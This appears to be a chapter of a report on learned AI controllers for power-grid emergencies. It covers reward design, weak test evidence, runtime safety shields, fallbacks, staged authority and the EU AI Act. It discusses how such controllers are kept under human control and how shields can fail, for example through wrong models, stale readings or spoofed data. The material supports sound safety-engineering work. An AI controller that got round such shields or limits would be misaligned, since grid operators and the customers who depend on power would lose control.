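Suppose an automatic scheme has handled 100 independent emergencies without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^100. Statisticians commonly ask how high p could be before the record would be surprising, meaning that it had less than a 5% chance of occurring:

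(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three because it divides three by the number of trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Emergencies without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

WECC normally has fewer than one event a year in the more serious categories. At that rate, 100 such events on the western grid would take more than a century to accumulate, and engineers would have replaced the equipment several times by then.

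The emergencies must also be independent. If one storm tests 100 relays with the same setting, the result is closer to one trial than to 100. Routine faults are common, but a relay's record of correctly clearing a thousand short circuits is little evidence of how it will behave under extreme load and low voltage.

Near misses provide more evidence without the damage. EPRI advises investigators to study what almost failed and what worked under stress, as well as what broke. Spain had many such events to study, because protection had frequently disconnected generators and customers due to high voltage before 2025. But the last warnings came too late for a slow review to help. Trips occurred on 22 April, six days before the blackout, and the North American deadline would have given owners until 20 August to decide whether their relays had acted correctly.

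## What changes when the fast controller is a learned AI model?

Investigators of past blackouts could often trace a wrong trip to one setting, such as 375 megawatts on an Ontario relay or three voltage dips a minute in a Virginia data centre. An engineer could then change that number and calculate the effect. A learned controller usually relies on a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic. A training program adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the results are good. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but no single weight determines when the controller acts.

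### A relay and a network compared

Relays and neural networks can both sort measurements into "fault" and "no fault". PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report from the relay committee of the engineering society IEEE, points out that practically every relay already does this. The distance relay in the earlier example calculates an impedance and compares it with 24 ohms. Engineers choose the quantity and the threshold using physics and experience. In machine learning, an algorithm finds the dividing line from data, and it may combine measurements into quantities with no clear physical meaning.

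| Task for people | Relay | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule | Look up the threshold, delay and logic | Print thousands of weights that mean little one by one |
| Predict a response | Calculate it by hand | Run the network on that exact case |
| Test it | Try values on both sides of each threshold | Sample a tiny share of the possible inputs |
| Keep it as approved | Control changes to settings and software | Freeze the weights, and test again after any retraining |
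| Explain a wrong action | Compare the recording with the setting | Replay the recording and estimate which inputs mattered |

A typical network with frozen weights produces the same output every time it receives the same input, so it is predictable in a narrow sense. But its output is hard to predict for inputs nobody has tested, whereas an engineer knows without testing that the relay will trip at 23 ohms and stay closed at 25.

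Testing is also harder because learned controllers usually take in far more information. A distance relay responds mainly to voltage, current and the angle between them. Testing every combination of 100 values of each would take a million tests, which a computer can manage. The controller in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) observes at least 167 numbers, including the load at 36 substations and the loading of 59 lines. Testing every combination of one high and one low value of each would take 2^167 tests, or about 10^50. Most of those combinations are physically impossible, but engineers still have to guess which of the rest matter.

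Relays are less transparent in practice than they appear in the table. PSRC describes a modern relay as basically an industrial computer, with settings for fault direction, phase selection and blocking logic as well as reach and delay. Two competent engineers can design quite different schemes for the same complicated grid. Readable settings also help only if someone reads them, and nobody at AEMO could read the counters in South Australia's wind turbines.

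PSRC also describes a relay in Colombia that failed to trip during a fault that blacked out part of the country. The utility then corrected the line's length in its records and had to calculate new settings. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with conventional settings, varies them, simulates faults and keeps the versions that score best. The algorithm recommended a zone 1 reach of 71% of the line, compared with 86% by the conventional method, and raised the score from 27.8% to 50.2%. The algorithm was designed to maximise that score, so the increase is weak evidence of better protection. But the result was a short list of numbers that an engineer could check before anyone loaded them into a relay. Companies can use AI this way and keep most of their advance oversight.

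A neural network inside the fast device is harder to keep under control after approval than a relay setting. PSRC warns that the network may need retraining whenever the grid's layout or operating conditions change. Retraining can alter any of the network's responses, including ones that passed earlier tests. A relay setting can also become outdated, as the zone 2 setting at substation A did when a neighbour built substation D, but an engineer can work out exactly which faults the change affects.

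Engineers can trace a learned model's mistake, but the answer is less useful than it is for a relay. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, or find changes to the input that would have reversed it. For the relay on an overloaded line in 2003, the equivalent answer was a shorter reach, which an engineer could set the same day. With a learned model, engineers may find out which inputs mattered and still have to retrain it to correct the error. Many companies cannot yet trace mistakes at all. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why.

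### How a controller learns to shed load

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. It observes the state of a grid, takes an action and receives a score, called a reward, for what follows. Training repeats this many times, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the program's weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yue and Wang, 2021) applied the method to disconnecting customers when voltage is too low.

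A training run for such a controller might begin with a simulated short circuit that leaves the voltage at 80% of normal. Every tenth of a second, the controller receives the voltage and remaining load at each substation and decides whether and where to disconnect a block of customers. The simulator calculates the effect and returns new voltages. After several seconds the run ends, the program adds up the rewards, and another run starts with a different fault. At first the controller acts almost at random. After thousands of runs, engineers freeze its weights.

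Once trained, the controller only has to do arithmetic that takes milliseconds, so it is usually faster than a program that simulates or optimises the grid afresh for each emergency.

The reward is the main place where people decide what the controller should do. Zhang and colleagues included a standard for how quickly voltage must recover after a fault. Designers also have to weigh low voltage against lost supply. Suppose a controller loses one point for each megawatt it disconnects and either 50 or 100 points for each second of low voltage:

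| Action | Score at 50 points a second | Score at 100 points a second |
|---|---|---|
| Shed 200 MW at once; voltage is low for 0.5 seconds | −225 | −250 |
| Shed 100 MW; voltage is low for 2 seconds | −200 | −300 |

At 50 points, the controller learns to shed less load and let the grid recover more slowly, while at 100 it learns to shed more load immediately. The switch happens at about 67 points.

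Anyone can read and debate that penalty, but it gives people much less control than a protection setting, because nobody can tell from 67 points a second at what voltage a particular suburb will lose power. The reward in this example also treats all megawatts alike, so the controller would disconnect a hospital as readily as a car park unless its designers set a higher penalty for disconnecting the hospital or made it impossible for the controller to do so.

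Other controllers can take different actions. The controller that observes 167 numbers adjusts ten generators, each with five possible output levels, which gives nearly ten million combinations. Some designs switch lines to reroute power.

### What the experiments found

In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a controller called Grid Mind to keep voltages within limits on a standard test grid with 14 connection points. They reported promising results in tens of thousands of simulated scenarios, but this early success turned out to be less impressive than it looked.

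A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the experiment. Grid Mind could choose among five target voltages for each generator, but it had learned only two combinations, which between them worked in every scenario. The test grid never had low voltage, even with all loads at 120% of normal. Three generators started with their voltages set too high, and lowering them was enough. Both combinations were simple enough for an engineer to write down. The thousands of scenarios repeated one easy problem, so their number made the evidence look far stronger than it was.

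Later work compared learned controllers with the automatic schemes they might replace. In Zhang and colleagues' case studies, their learned controller acted sooner and more effectively than a conventional undervoltage relay. Researchers at PNNL developed a similar emergency controller that responds within milliseconds. According to TMCnet's *AI Slashes Grid Outage Impact with Millisecond Emergency Response*, the PNNL controller reduced the number of customers affected by 20% to 65% and sped up the grid's recovery by 16% on average. A reduction of that size would have spared between 220,000 and 715,000 of the 1.1 million customers whom relays disconnected in Britain in 2019. But PNNL had not yet extended the system to grids as large as western North America's, and an average improvement does not show how badly a controller performs in the worst case.

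Averages can hide a serious failure. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), researchers trained controllers on a 14-point grid and then ran them, without retraining, on a grid they had never encountered. Over 20 runs, the simulated grid stayed in operation for an average of 190.2 steps. If the maximum was 200, as it appears to have been in the same paper's test on a larger grid, the average would fit 19 perfect runs and one collapse after four steps:

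(19 × 200 + 4) ÷ 20 = 190.2

It would also fit several failures near the end. Operators would want to know which happened, because an immediate collapse leaves them no time to take over.

On the larger grid, all four versions of the controller, including the simplest, completed every run. Average peak line loading ranged from 87% to 98% of the limit, so some versions left more margin than others. The test was too easy to show which would survive a real emergency.

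### Where AI works in grids now

Most AI that grid companies use today makes forecasts or advises people. ERCOT's 2025 paper lists only two current uses of machine learning in its own work. One tool forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects unusual market prices. Wilden's October 2026 account describes utilities using AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first.

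In China, AI has a larger role in scheduling. In July 2026, the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI system for a 10-gigawatt group of hydroelectric, wind and solar plants. The system handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading, according to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026). A company official told the state news agency that forecasting river flows and planning operations now takes about ten minutes, down from one to two hours. That speed would have been useful in Spain during the morning, when operators were deciding which plants to start, but not in the final minute.

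Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, has gone further by letting AI act on the grid without approval for each action. Its system predicts imbalances between supply and demand and buys control energy, the power that corrects them, on the most favourable market. Swissgrid says AI now deploys this energy "completely automatically" while the operator keeps an overview of the grid.

Swissgrid's reason for automating is that its specialists had all the data they needed but often could not analyse it quickly enough. An operator who could not do the analysis in time to make the decision is unlikely to do it in time to check the decision, so the overview probably means watching the grid for bad results. That may be good enough here, because a poor purchase mainly costs money, and generators' governors and load-shedding relays are still there to catch a serious imbalance.

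Some protection equipment also uses neural networks, in a very limited role. When lightning strikes one of a line's three wires, breakers can disconnect that wire alone and reconnect it about a second later. Sometimes a weaker arc keeps burning, sustained by the electric field of the other two wires. If the breakers close before it goes out, the fault returns and the whole line trips. PSRC describes a commercial relay with a small neural network that uses the disconnected wire's voltage to detect whether the arc has gone out. In one recorded fault, this kind of detection could have cut the wait before reconnection from 1.2 seconds to 0.5.

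That network acts faster than any person could, and its developers limited the damage it can do. They trained it on simulations and many real recordings from customers. It performs one narrow task, and the relay weighs its output against the results of conventional methods. A mistake could cause the grid to lose one line, which operators should already be prepared for.

Several other projects are trials or research. The California grid operator began piloting generative AI for managing equipment outages in 2025 (Smart Energy International, *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, 2025). *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes an assistant from an American national laboratory that helps operators interpret alarms. The US Energy Department is funding tools to support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid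 Burden*, 2026). In Europe, the research project AI4REALNET (2026) is developing reinforcement learning agents as assistants, with an alarm function and an interface for working with people.

Vendors describe a bigger change. OATI, which supplies the Californian pilot, defines "agentic" AI as software that acts independently towards a goal. But OATI also promises in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the technology will give operators usable information without replacing them, and the pilot supports this more modest promise.

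Reinforcement learning for emergencies is still mostly confined to simulators. Viebahn et al. (2022) called the use of reinforcement learning to advise grid operators a research niche without substantial deployment. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) still describes deployment as challenging because of safety constraints, the amount of training required and rare but critical failures. Jendrian (2026), a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, demonstrated corrective actions for transmission grids live at a conference in September 2026.

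### What grid bodies want people to decide

Grid organisations generally want AI to advise human operators rather than make decisions. ERCOT presents machine learning mainly as a way to give its operators recommendations during critical moments. It is wary of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because their answers are probabilistic and they have no built-in model of the physics. But ERCOT also hopes AI-driven automation will reduce manual errors, so it has not ruled out letting software act.

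CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can leave people understanding less about how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. The PNNL report *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) calls for interfaces that let people check an AI system's solutions and stay actively involved. PSRC expects AI to assist protection engineers but never replace them. It advises companies to start using AI at less critical sites and keep comparing the results with those of a conventional method.

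These positions are sensible for decisions that take minutes, but they are much harder to apply to a controller that sheds load in half a second, because nobody can check its solution before it acts. In an earlier PNNL report, *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) say operators will accept a new tool only if they can take manual control when it malfunctions. With a fast controller, operators would have to notice the malfunction during normal operation and switch the controller off before an emergency.

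Taking over also requires practice. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career, yet must stay competent at them. If AI also handles the routine cases, operators will have even fewer chances to learn how the grid responds.

### When would learning be worth it?

The main argument for learned control is that fixed settings no longer suit the grid. *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) explains that small generators on local networks have made the load behind each relay more erratic, so a scheme that disconnects fixed circuits at preset frequencies may fail to bring the frequency back within safe limits.

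In the earlier example of a grid that loses 20% of its generation, three blocks removed 21% of the load and stopped the frequency from falling at about 48.6 Hz. If rooftop solar panels halved what each block removes on a sunny afternoon, three blocks would remove only 10.5%, and five would remove 18.5%. Without help from governors, the frequency would keep falling until the sixth and last block disconnected at 48.0 Hz. A controller that knew the actual load on each circuit could disconnect enough at the first step and avoid cutting off too many customers after a smaller loss.

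But a scheme can adapt without learning. The same paper proposes optimisation with explicit constraints to prevent excessive shedding at each stage, and engineers can read those constraints and the equations behind them. Software could also recalculate the list of circuits every few minutes and leave the fast switching to an ordinary relay. A company proposing a learned controller should have to show that it does better than both these alternatives and an old fixed scheme.

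PSRC raises a similar question about protection. It asks why a neural network would do better than a relay that has failed if both use the same measurements, and why anyone should expect the network to work if it instead uses abstract patterns with no visible link to the physics. PSRC criticises many research papers for replacing proven methods without answering these questions. It sees better prospects for neural networks where engineers have no precise physical model, and the surviving arc is a good example.

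A serious objection to learned controllers is that they have few real emergencies to train on. PSRC estimates that China's largest grid company had about one fault a year for every 310 kilometres of high-voltage line. At that rate, a 100-kilometre line would take about 31 years to have ten faults. Developers can simulate faults or use recordings from other lines, though these recordings may not match the line they want to protect.

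A simulator can generate millions of faults for training, but it also reproduces its designers' mistakes. For instance, a controller trained on Red Eléctrica's planning assumptions would have learned to rely on voltage support that wasn't there. PSRC adds that AI methods tend to perform poorly on patterns that were not in their training data, whereas physics-based relays at least fail "predictably" and are easier to correct.

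Developers can also leave out dangerous combinations without meaning to. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), a proof of concept on a nine-point test grid, each training run has 20 steps. Each of three loads can make at most one large jump, of around 50% up or down, and the program generates the three loads independently. Even if every load jumped once, at a random step, all three would jump together in the same direction in only one run in 1,600:

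(1/20)² × (1/2)² = 1/1,600

Real customers are not independent, as Virginia's data centres showed. Designers can add such events to the training only once they know about them.

A high success rate can also be misleading. PSRC calculates that a protection method that was right 99.9% of the time would still cause dozens of errors a day if a major grid used it widely. By comparison, relays across the western North American grid misoperated a little over once every two days in late 2025. WECC's misoperation rate of 4.3% makes them look worse because it leaves out the many times a relay correctly did nothing. A learned replacement would also have to match the relays' record of correctly doing nothing.

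Identical controllers may also fail together, like the three relays that shared a wrong setting. PSRC notes that duplicating software does not make it more reliable. The danger grows with the number of devices that share a model. China's virtual power plants, which use software to coordinate scattered equipment such as car chargers, could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts of supply and demand in June 2026, according to Xinhua. A faulty update that reached a fifth of that capacity could move about as much power as Virginia's data centres did in July, though on a much larger grid.

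Training several networks separately would help a little, because they would probably make different small mistakes. But if they all learned from one simulator, they could all repeat the simulator's large mistakes. An independent back-up for a learned controller therefore has to work on a different principle, and an ordinary relay with a readable setting is an obvious choice.

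## Can a learned controller be held within limits it cannot change?

Engineers can't test every action a neural network might take, but they can put a simpler device, called a runtime shield, between the network and the grid. Before any equipment carries out an action the network proposes, the shield uses a small model of the grid to predict the result. If the predicted result is within the grid's limits, the shield passes the action unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the action to the nearest permitted one or, if there is none, hands control to a fallback such as a fixed automatic scheme.

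For a voltage limit, the shield solves this problem:

choose the action a that makes |a − p| as small as possible, while V(a) ≤ Vmax − m

Here p is the proposed action, V(a) is the voltage the model predicts after action a, Vmax is the limit and m is a safety margin. Engineers choose the limit, the margin and the model, and store them where neither the learned controller nor its training program can change them. With a model this simple, they can work out the shield's response by hand, as they can with a relay. But the shield checks only for the dangers they included, so a shield on voltage would let a controller disconnect a hospital if the voltage stayed in range.

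### From aircraft to grids

One such device saved a human pilot, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, saw the danger and radioed three times for the student to recover, but could not take control of the student's aircraft. An automatic system then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up.

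Control engineers developed a similar design called Simplex, which switches between a high-performance controller and one they can trust more (Lui Sha, 2001, described in Crenshaw, 2008). The Boeing 777 paired new flight-control software with a second controller based on the older 747's. Engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment and updating software while it ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

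Engineers using Simplex normally have to prove beforehand that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made during operation. In its case study, the checks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally issued unsafe commands.

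A shield has to predict far enough ahead for its fallback to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. Similarly, suppose a grid's voltage limit is 420 kilovolts, and the voltage is at 418 and rising by half a kilovolt per second, as it did in parts of Spain. A shield that predicts only a tenth of a second ahead will expect 418.05 and let the controller continue. If the fallback needs ten seconds to take effect, the voltage will reach 423, so the shield should have switched at 415.

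Many recent designs handle this with a control barrier function, which restricts how quickly the grid may approach a limit. A simple version for voltage is:

highest permitted rate of rise = k × (limit − voltage)

If k is 0.1 per second, the voltage may rise by at most 1 kilovolt per second at 410 kilovolts, 0.2 at 418, and not at all at 420.

### Trimming 600 megavars to 300

Suppose the voltage at a substation is steady at 412 kilovolts, the limit is 420 and the margin is 2, so the predicted voltage may reach 418. The learned controller proposes adding 600 megavars of reactive power, perhaps to help a neighbouring area where voltage is low. The shield's model assumes that each megavar raises the voltage by 0.02 kilovolts:

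412 + 600 × 0.02 = 424 kV

This is too high. The largest permitted change is (418 − 412) ÷ 0.02, or 300 megavars, so the shield reduces the action to that amount.

But each megavar might actually raise the voltage by 0.04 kilovolts, for instance because nearby generators that usually steady it are out of service. Then even the trimmed action would bring the voltage to 424 kilovolts, the level the shield was supposed to prevent.

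| Action | Voltage if the true figure is 0.02 | Voltage if the true figure is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 megavars, as proposed | 424 kV | 436 kV |
| 300 megavars, trimmed on the assumption of 0.02 | 418 kV | 424 kV |
| 150 megavars, trimmed on the assumption of 0.04 | 415 kV | 418 kV |

A larger fixed margin is only a partial remedy. With a margin of 4, the mistaken shield would permit 200 megavars and the voltage would stop at exactly 420. But if the voltage had started at 404, the shield would permit all 600 megavars with the same margin, and the voltage would reach 428. The error grows with the size of the action, so engineers need to allow for it in the model as well as in the margin.

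Several shields can also fail together even when each is correct by itself. Suppose two controllers have equal effect on this substation's voltage. Each shield reads 412 kilovolts and permits 300 megavars, and the two controllers together raise the voltage to 424 kilovolts. Someone has to divide the available voltage margin between the controllers beforehand, much as someone would have to assign data centres different disconnection settings.

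The limit may also apply to the wrong part of the grid. Near Granada in 2025, the main grid's voltage was within this shield's limits just before a transformer tripped, probably because of high voltage on the smaller network behind it.

False measurements are another risk. Several studies by Georgia Tech researchers have shown that manipulated data can trick AI systems, according to the university's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). Saman Zonouz, who leads their laboratory, wants a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it. A shield that relies on the same instruments as the controller does not meet that goal, because one false reading can cause errors in both.

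### Too slow or too weak

A shield's predictions must arrive in time to be used. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) describes a shield for simulated grids that had 20 milliseconds for each round of calculations. On a test grid with ten generators, rounds averaged 15 milliseconds during a severe voltage disturbance, but the slowest took 87. The delays came when conditions were changing in the most complicated way, which is when a shield is most likely to matter. Engineers should therefore compare the longest computing time with the time limit, and decide what the equipment will do if an answer is late, such as holding the last permitted command.

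Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, studied shields that use only local measurements. They simulated a sudden 525-megawatt load increase on a grid with 39 connection points. The shields had to keep the frequency at each inverter (the power electronics that connect a solar farm or battery) within 0.07 hertz of normal. They succeeded when their time constant, a measure of how slowly they respond, was no more than about 12 milliseconds. With slower shields, the frequency began to break the limit, and this began sooner in a detailed simulation than in the simplified model used to design the shields, so testing only on the simplified model would have made a slow shield look safe.

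Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese then limited how much extra power the inverters could supply. Two of them reached their maximum, and the frequency at one fell below the limit. The shields had signalled for more power than the inverters could supply. A grid company that relies on such a shield must therefore keep enough power in reserve, which costs money every day.

*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) calls an early framework of this type preliminary. It warns that calculating how fast the frequency is changing can amplify measurement noise, so engineers have to design the measurement and the shield together.

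### The April 2026 study

Gitesh Malik of Delhi Technological University tested a shield meant to prevent overloaded lines in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. The learned controller could disconnect one line at a time or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulated the next step. If the simulation showed any line exceeding 98% of its limit, the shield replaced the action with doing nothing.

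In the hardest test, Malik forced a line out of service on a 14-point grid and let each version run for up to 200 steps. One version was hierarchical: a learned upper level chose general changes to the network's layout, and a lower level decided whether they were feasible. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Version | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
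| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the ordinary controller's survival time, which is strong evidence that it blocked harmful actions. But lines still reached 114% of their limit on average, although the shield was meant to stop them at 98%. This is probably because the forced outage had already overloaded other lines and neither doing nothing nor disconnecting another line would relieve them, so the shield had no good action to substitute for a bad one.

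The hierarchical version performed best, with only one veto in every four runs, so most of its advantage over the ordinary shielded controller probably came from better proposals. Malik did not report the same outage test for a hierarchical controller without a shield, so how much the shield contributed is unknown. On a larger grid, where every version survived, adding the shield lowered the hierarchical controller's peak loading from 98% to 87%. The ordinary controller peaked at 88% without a shield.

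Even a perfect record over 20 runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, by the calculation used earlier for automatic schemes. The shield also predicted outcomes using the simulator's own model of the grid, which is like knowing the true effect of each megavar in the voltage example. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast approximate model or cautious assumptions, and that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that develop later. The paper is an unfinished draft, with a note to insert the missing charts. It supports further trials, but not yet control of a real grid.

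### What a formal guarantee covers

Simulations test only the cases that are run, but Albustami and colleagues calculated an envelope containing every path their simulated grids could take under stated conditions. If the whole envelope stays within the limits, no disturbance allowed by those conditions can push the simulated grid past them.

They certified two cases, one for voltage on a four-generator grid over 1.5 seconds and the other for frequency on the ten-generator grid over 2.5 seconds. In both, demand rose smoothly by 2% and could differ from the forecast by about 1%. These conditions are mild compared with the events that cause blackouts.

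The shield also helped in harder cases, but without a guarantee. When demand rose by 15%, the shield cut the worst voltage violation by about four-fifths. When demand rose by 20%, the simulation without the shield collapsed after 2.6 seconds, while the shielded grid lasted the full 3.8 seconds with some voltages outside the normal range. The shield could not adjust the generators far enough to keep every voltage in range.

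The proof assumes that equipment responds smoothly. It leaves out protection logic and the hard limits built into generator controls, even though relays that disconnected equipment drove the cascades of 2003 and 2025. The method also became impractical on a 140-point grid because a preparatory calculation didn't finish in a reasonable time. Albustami and colleagues tested it with ordinary generator controls, though they designed it to work with learned ones too.

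Guarantees are even harder to get from training alone. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot ensure that an action will respect a limit. Methods that adjust the penalties for violations during training are expected to be safe only once training has settled, and can produce unsafe actions before then. Better training can reduce the number of actions the shield has to correct. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) used human guidance to correct unsafe actions during training, and its controller kept voltages safer than the learned controllers it was compared with.

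Trimming alone does not provide a guarantee either. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review that also covers power systems, describes a method that moved each unsafe action to the nearest feasible one. The worst remaining voltage violation was 1.04% of normal voltage. On a 400-kilovolt grid that would be about 4 kilovolts, twice the margin in the worked example. The review concludes that such a method needs a fallback before anyone can call its limits hard.

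### Limits, versions and updates

The engineers responsible for the operating envelope should set the shield's limits, and the team that trained the controller should not be able to change them. That team has an interest in high limits, which make the controller look better and the shield intervene less often. Owners of remedial action schemes can change some thresholds without new approval, but the rules for changing a shield's limits should be stricter, because raising one by a few kilovolts could allow many actions that the shield used to block.

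Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not verify a shield again each time the main controller changes. This helps because grid companies may have to retrain controllers often. But retraining can change how a controller behaves inside its limits, so the company should freeze each version and treat a retrained one as a new device. It should record which version was running at any time, who approved it and which tests it passed, and keep the previous version ready to restore. The shield's model needs the same kind of change control as relays, because a new line or power station can make it wrong.

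The December 2025 guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners, advises companies to log an AI system's inputs and outputs. For a shielded controller, the log should include every action the shield trimmed or replaced. If the shield starts intervening more often, the controller may no longer suit the grid, even though it has broken no limit.

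### Giving a controller authority in stages

The agencies advise companies to begin on dedicated test systems, continue with realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then test in live operation. A company could apply this to a voltage controller as follows:

| Stage | What the controller may do | What engineers can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Control a simulated grid through real hardware | Whether the controller and shield respond correctly and in time |
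| Parallel running | Read live measurements and record proposals, with no authority to act | How its proposals differ from the existing scheme's actions |
| Small authority | Change up to 50 megavars every five minutes at one substation | Whether voltage responds as the shield's model predicts |
| Wider authority | Make larger changes or act at more substations | Whether several controllers work safely together |

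Parallel running is cheap and safe, but engineers cannot see how the controller's own actions would affect the grid. In the third stage they can see this at little risk, because 50 megavars would raise the voltage by only 2 kilovolts even at the higher sensitivity.

The time limit matters as much as the size limit. A controller that could add 50 megavars every tenth of a second would reach 600 in just over a second. If the voltage reading were two seconds old, the shield would check each change against the same 412 kilovolts and approve all of them.

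Before each stage, the company should decide what evidence would justify giving the controller more authority and what evidence would justify taking it back. Routine operation can provide much of this evidence for everyday voltage control, but not for emergencies so rare that a hundred trials might take a century. A controller meant for such emergencies has to rely more on its shield and fallback.

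### A fallback that works

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to systems without AI, and planning how staff would bypass or replace a failed AI system. They allow the fallback to be either conventional automation or manual control, but only conventional automation is realistic in an event that lasts seconds.

Malik's shield fell back on doing nothing, which can be dangerous when the grid is already in trouble. For voltage control, a fixed scheme that switches reactors at set voltage levels would be a better fallback. It should run continuously in the background on live measurements so that it is ready when the shield hands over control.

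Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller may resume control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "latched" systems, which stay with the backup until a set condition is met, from those that return control as soon as the danger passes. A latched design suits a grid emergency because it prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. The condition could be that an engineer has reviewed what happened and approved the switch back.

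Operators should practise switching the model off on ordinary days. These drills test whether the fallback takes over properly and help staff keep their manual skills.

The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control when no person is involved in the decision. A company that followed this advice strictly would leave half-second control decisions to a conventional device.

### Can a shield be both safe and useful?

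Critics can argue that a tight shield removes the benefit of a learned controller, and that loosening it removes the safety. The voltage example supports them, because the cautious setting permits only a quarter of the proposed 600 megavars, while the looser one can let the voltage reach 424 kilovolts. Hobbs and colleagues also note that engineers who want to define the safe region explicitly in advance usually have to accept one smaller than the true region.

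Measuring the sensitivity can ease this conflict. The shield could first permit 100 megavars, which is safe at either sensitivity, and then measure the voltage. If it rises to 414 kilovolts, each megavar adds 0.02 kilovolts, and another 200 megavars are safe, for a total of 300. If it rises to 416, each megavar adds 0.04, and only 50 more are safe, for a total of 150. This could work for voltage that changes over minutes, but in a fast collapse there may be no time for a trial step.

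The objection is stronger for emergency load shedding, because shedding too much or too little can be dangerous, so blocking an action is not automatically safe. One solution is to keep the ordinary relays and give the learned controller a limited chance to act first. In the earlier example of a grid that loses 20% of its generation, the frequency takes 0.4 seconds to fall from 49.5 to 49 hertz. A learned controller could use that time to disconnect well-chosen customers, up to a fixed share of demand. If it did nothing, the relays would start shedding load at 49 hertz, as they do now.

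The company would still need to choose the cap carefully. With a cap of 10%, the controller could disconnect 10% of demand after a 2% loss of generation, creating a new imbalance four times as large as the first. A cap of 2% would prevent that, but the controller could then do little after a 20% loss. A company that cannot find a useful cap between the two would do better to improve its fixed scheme.

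## What do laws and regulators require?

A company that installs a learned load-shedding controller in Europe will have to follow the EU's AI Act as well as the grid codes that already apply to relays. In North America, it will have to follow reliability standards that engineers wrote with relays in mind. Neither set of rules forbids automatic action that is too fast for anyone to stop. They differ in who checks the device beforehand and who has to explain its errors.

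### When is grid AI a "safety component"?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In electricity supply, these are AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the supply. The Act does not cover an ordinary relay, because it excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If a neural network replaces the relay, the Act can apply even though the switching action is the same.

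EU lawmakers rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The definition excludes systems used only for purposes such as optimising performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

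A controller that sheds load to prevent a collapse would probably qualify on both grounds. The developer decides the intended purpose and might be tempted to call the controller an optimisation tool, but that label would do little to keep it from qualifying if a false operation could cut off power to someone who depends on a ventilator at home.

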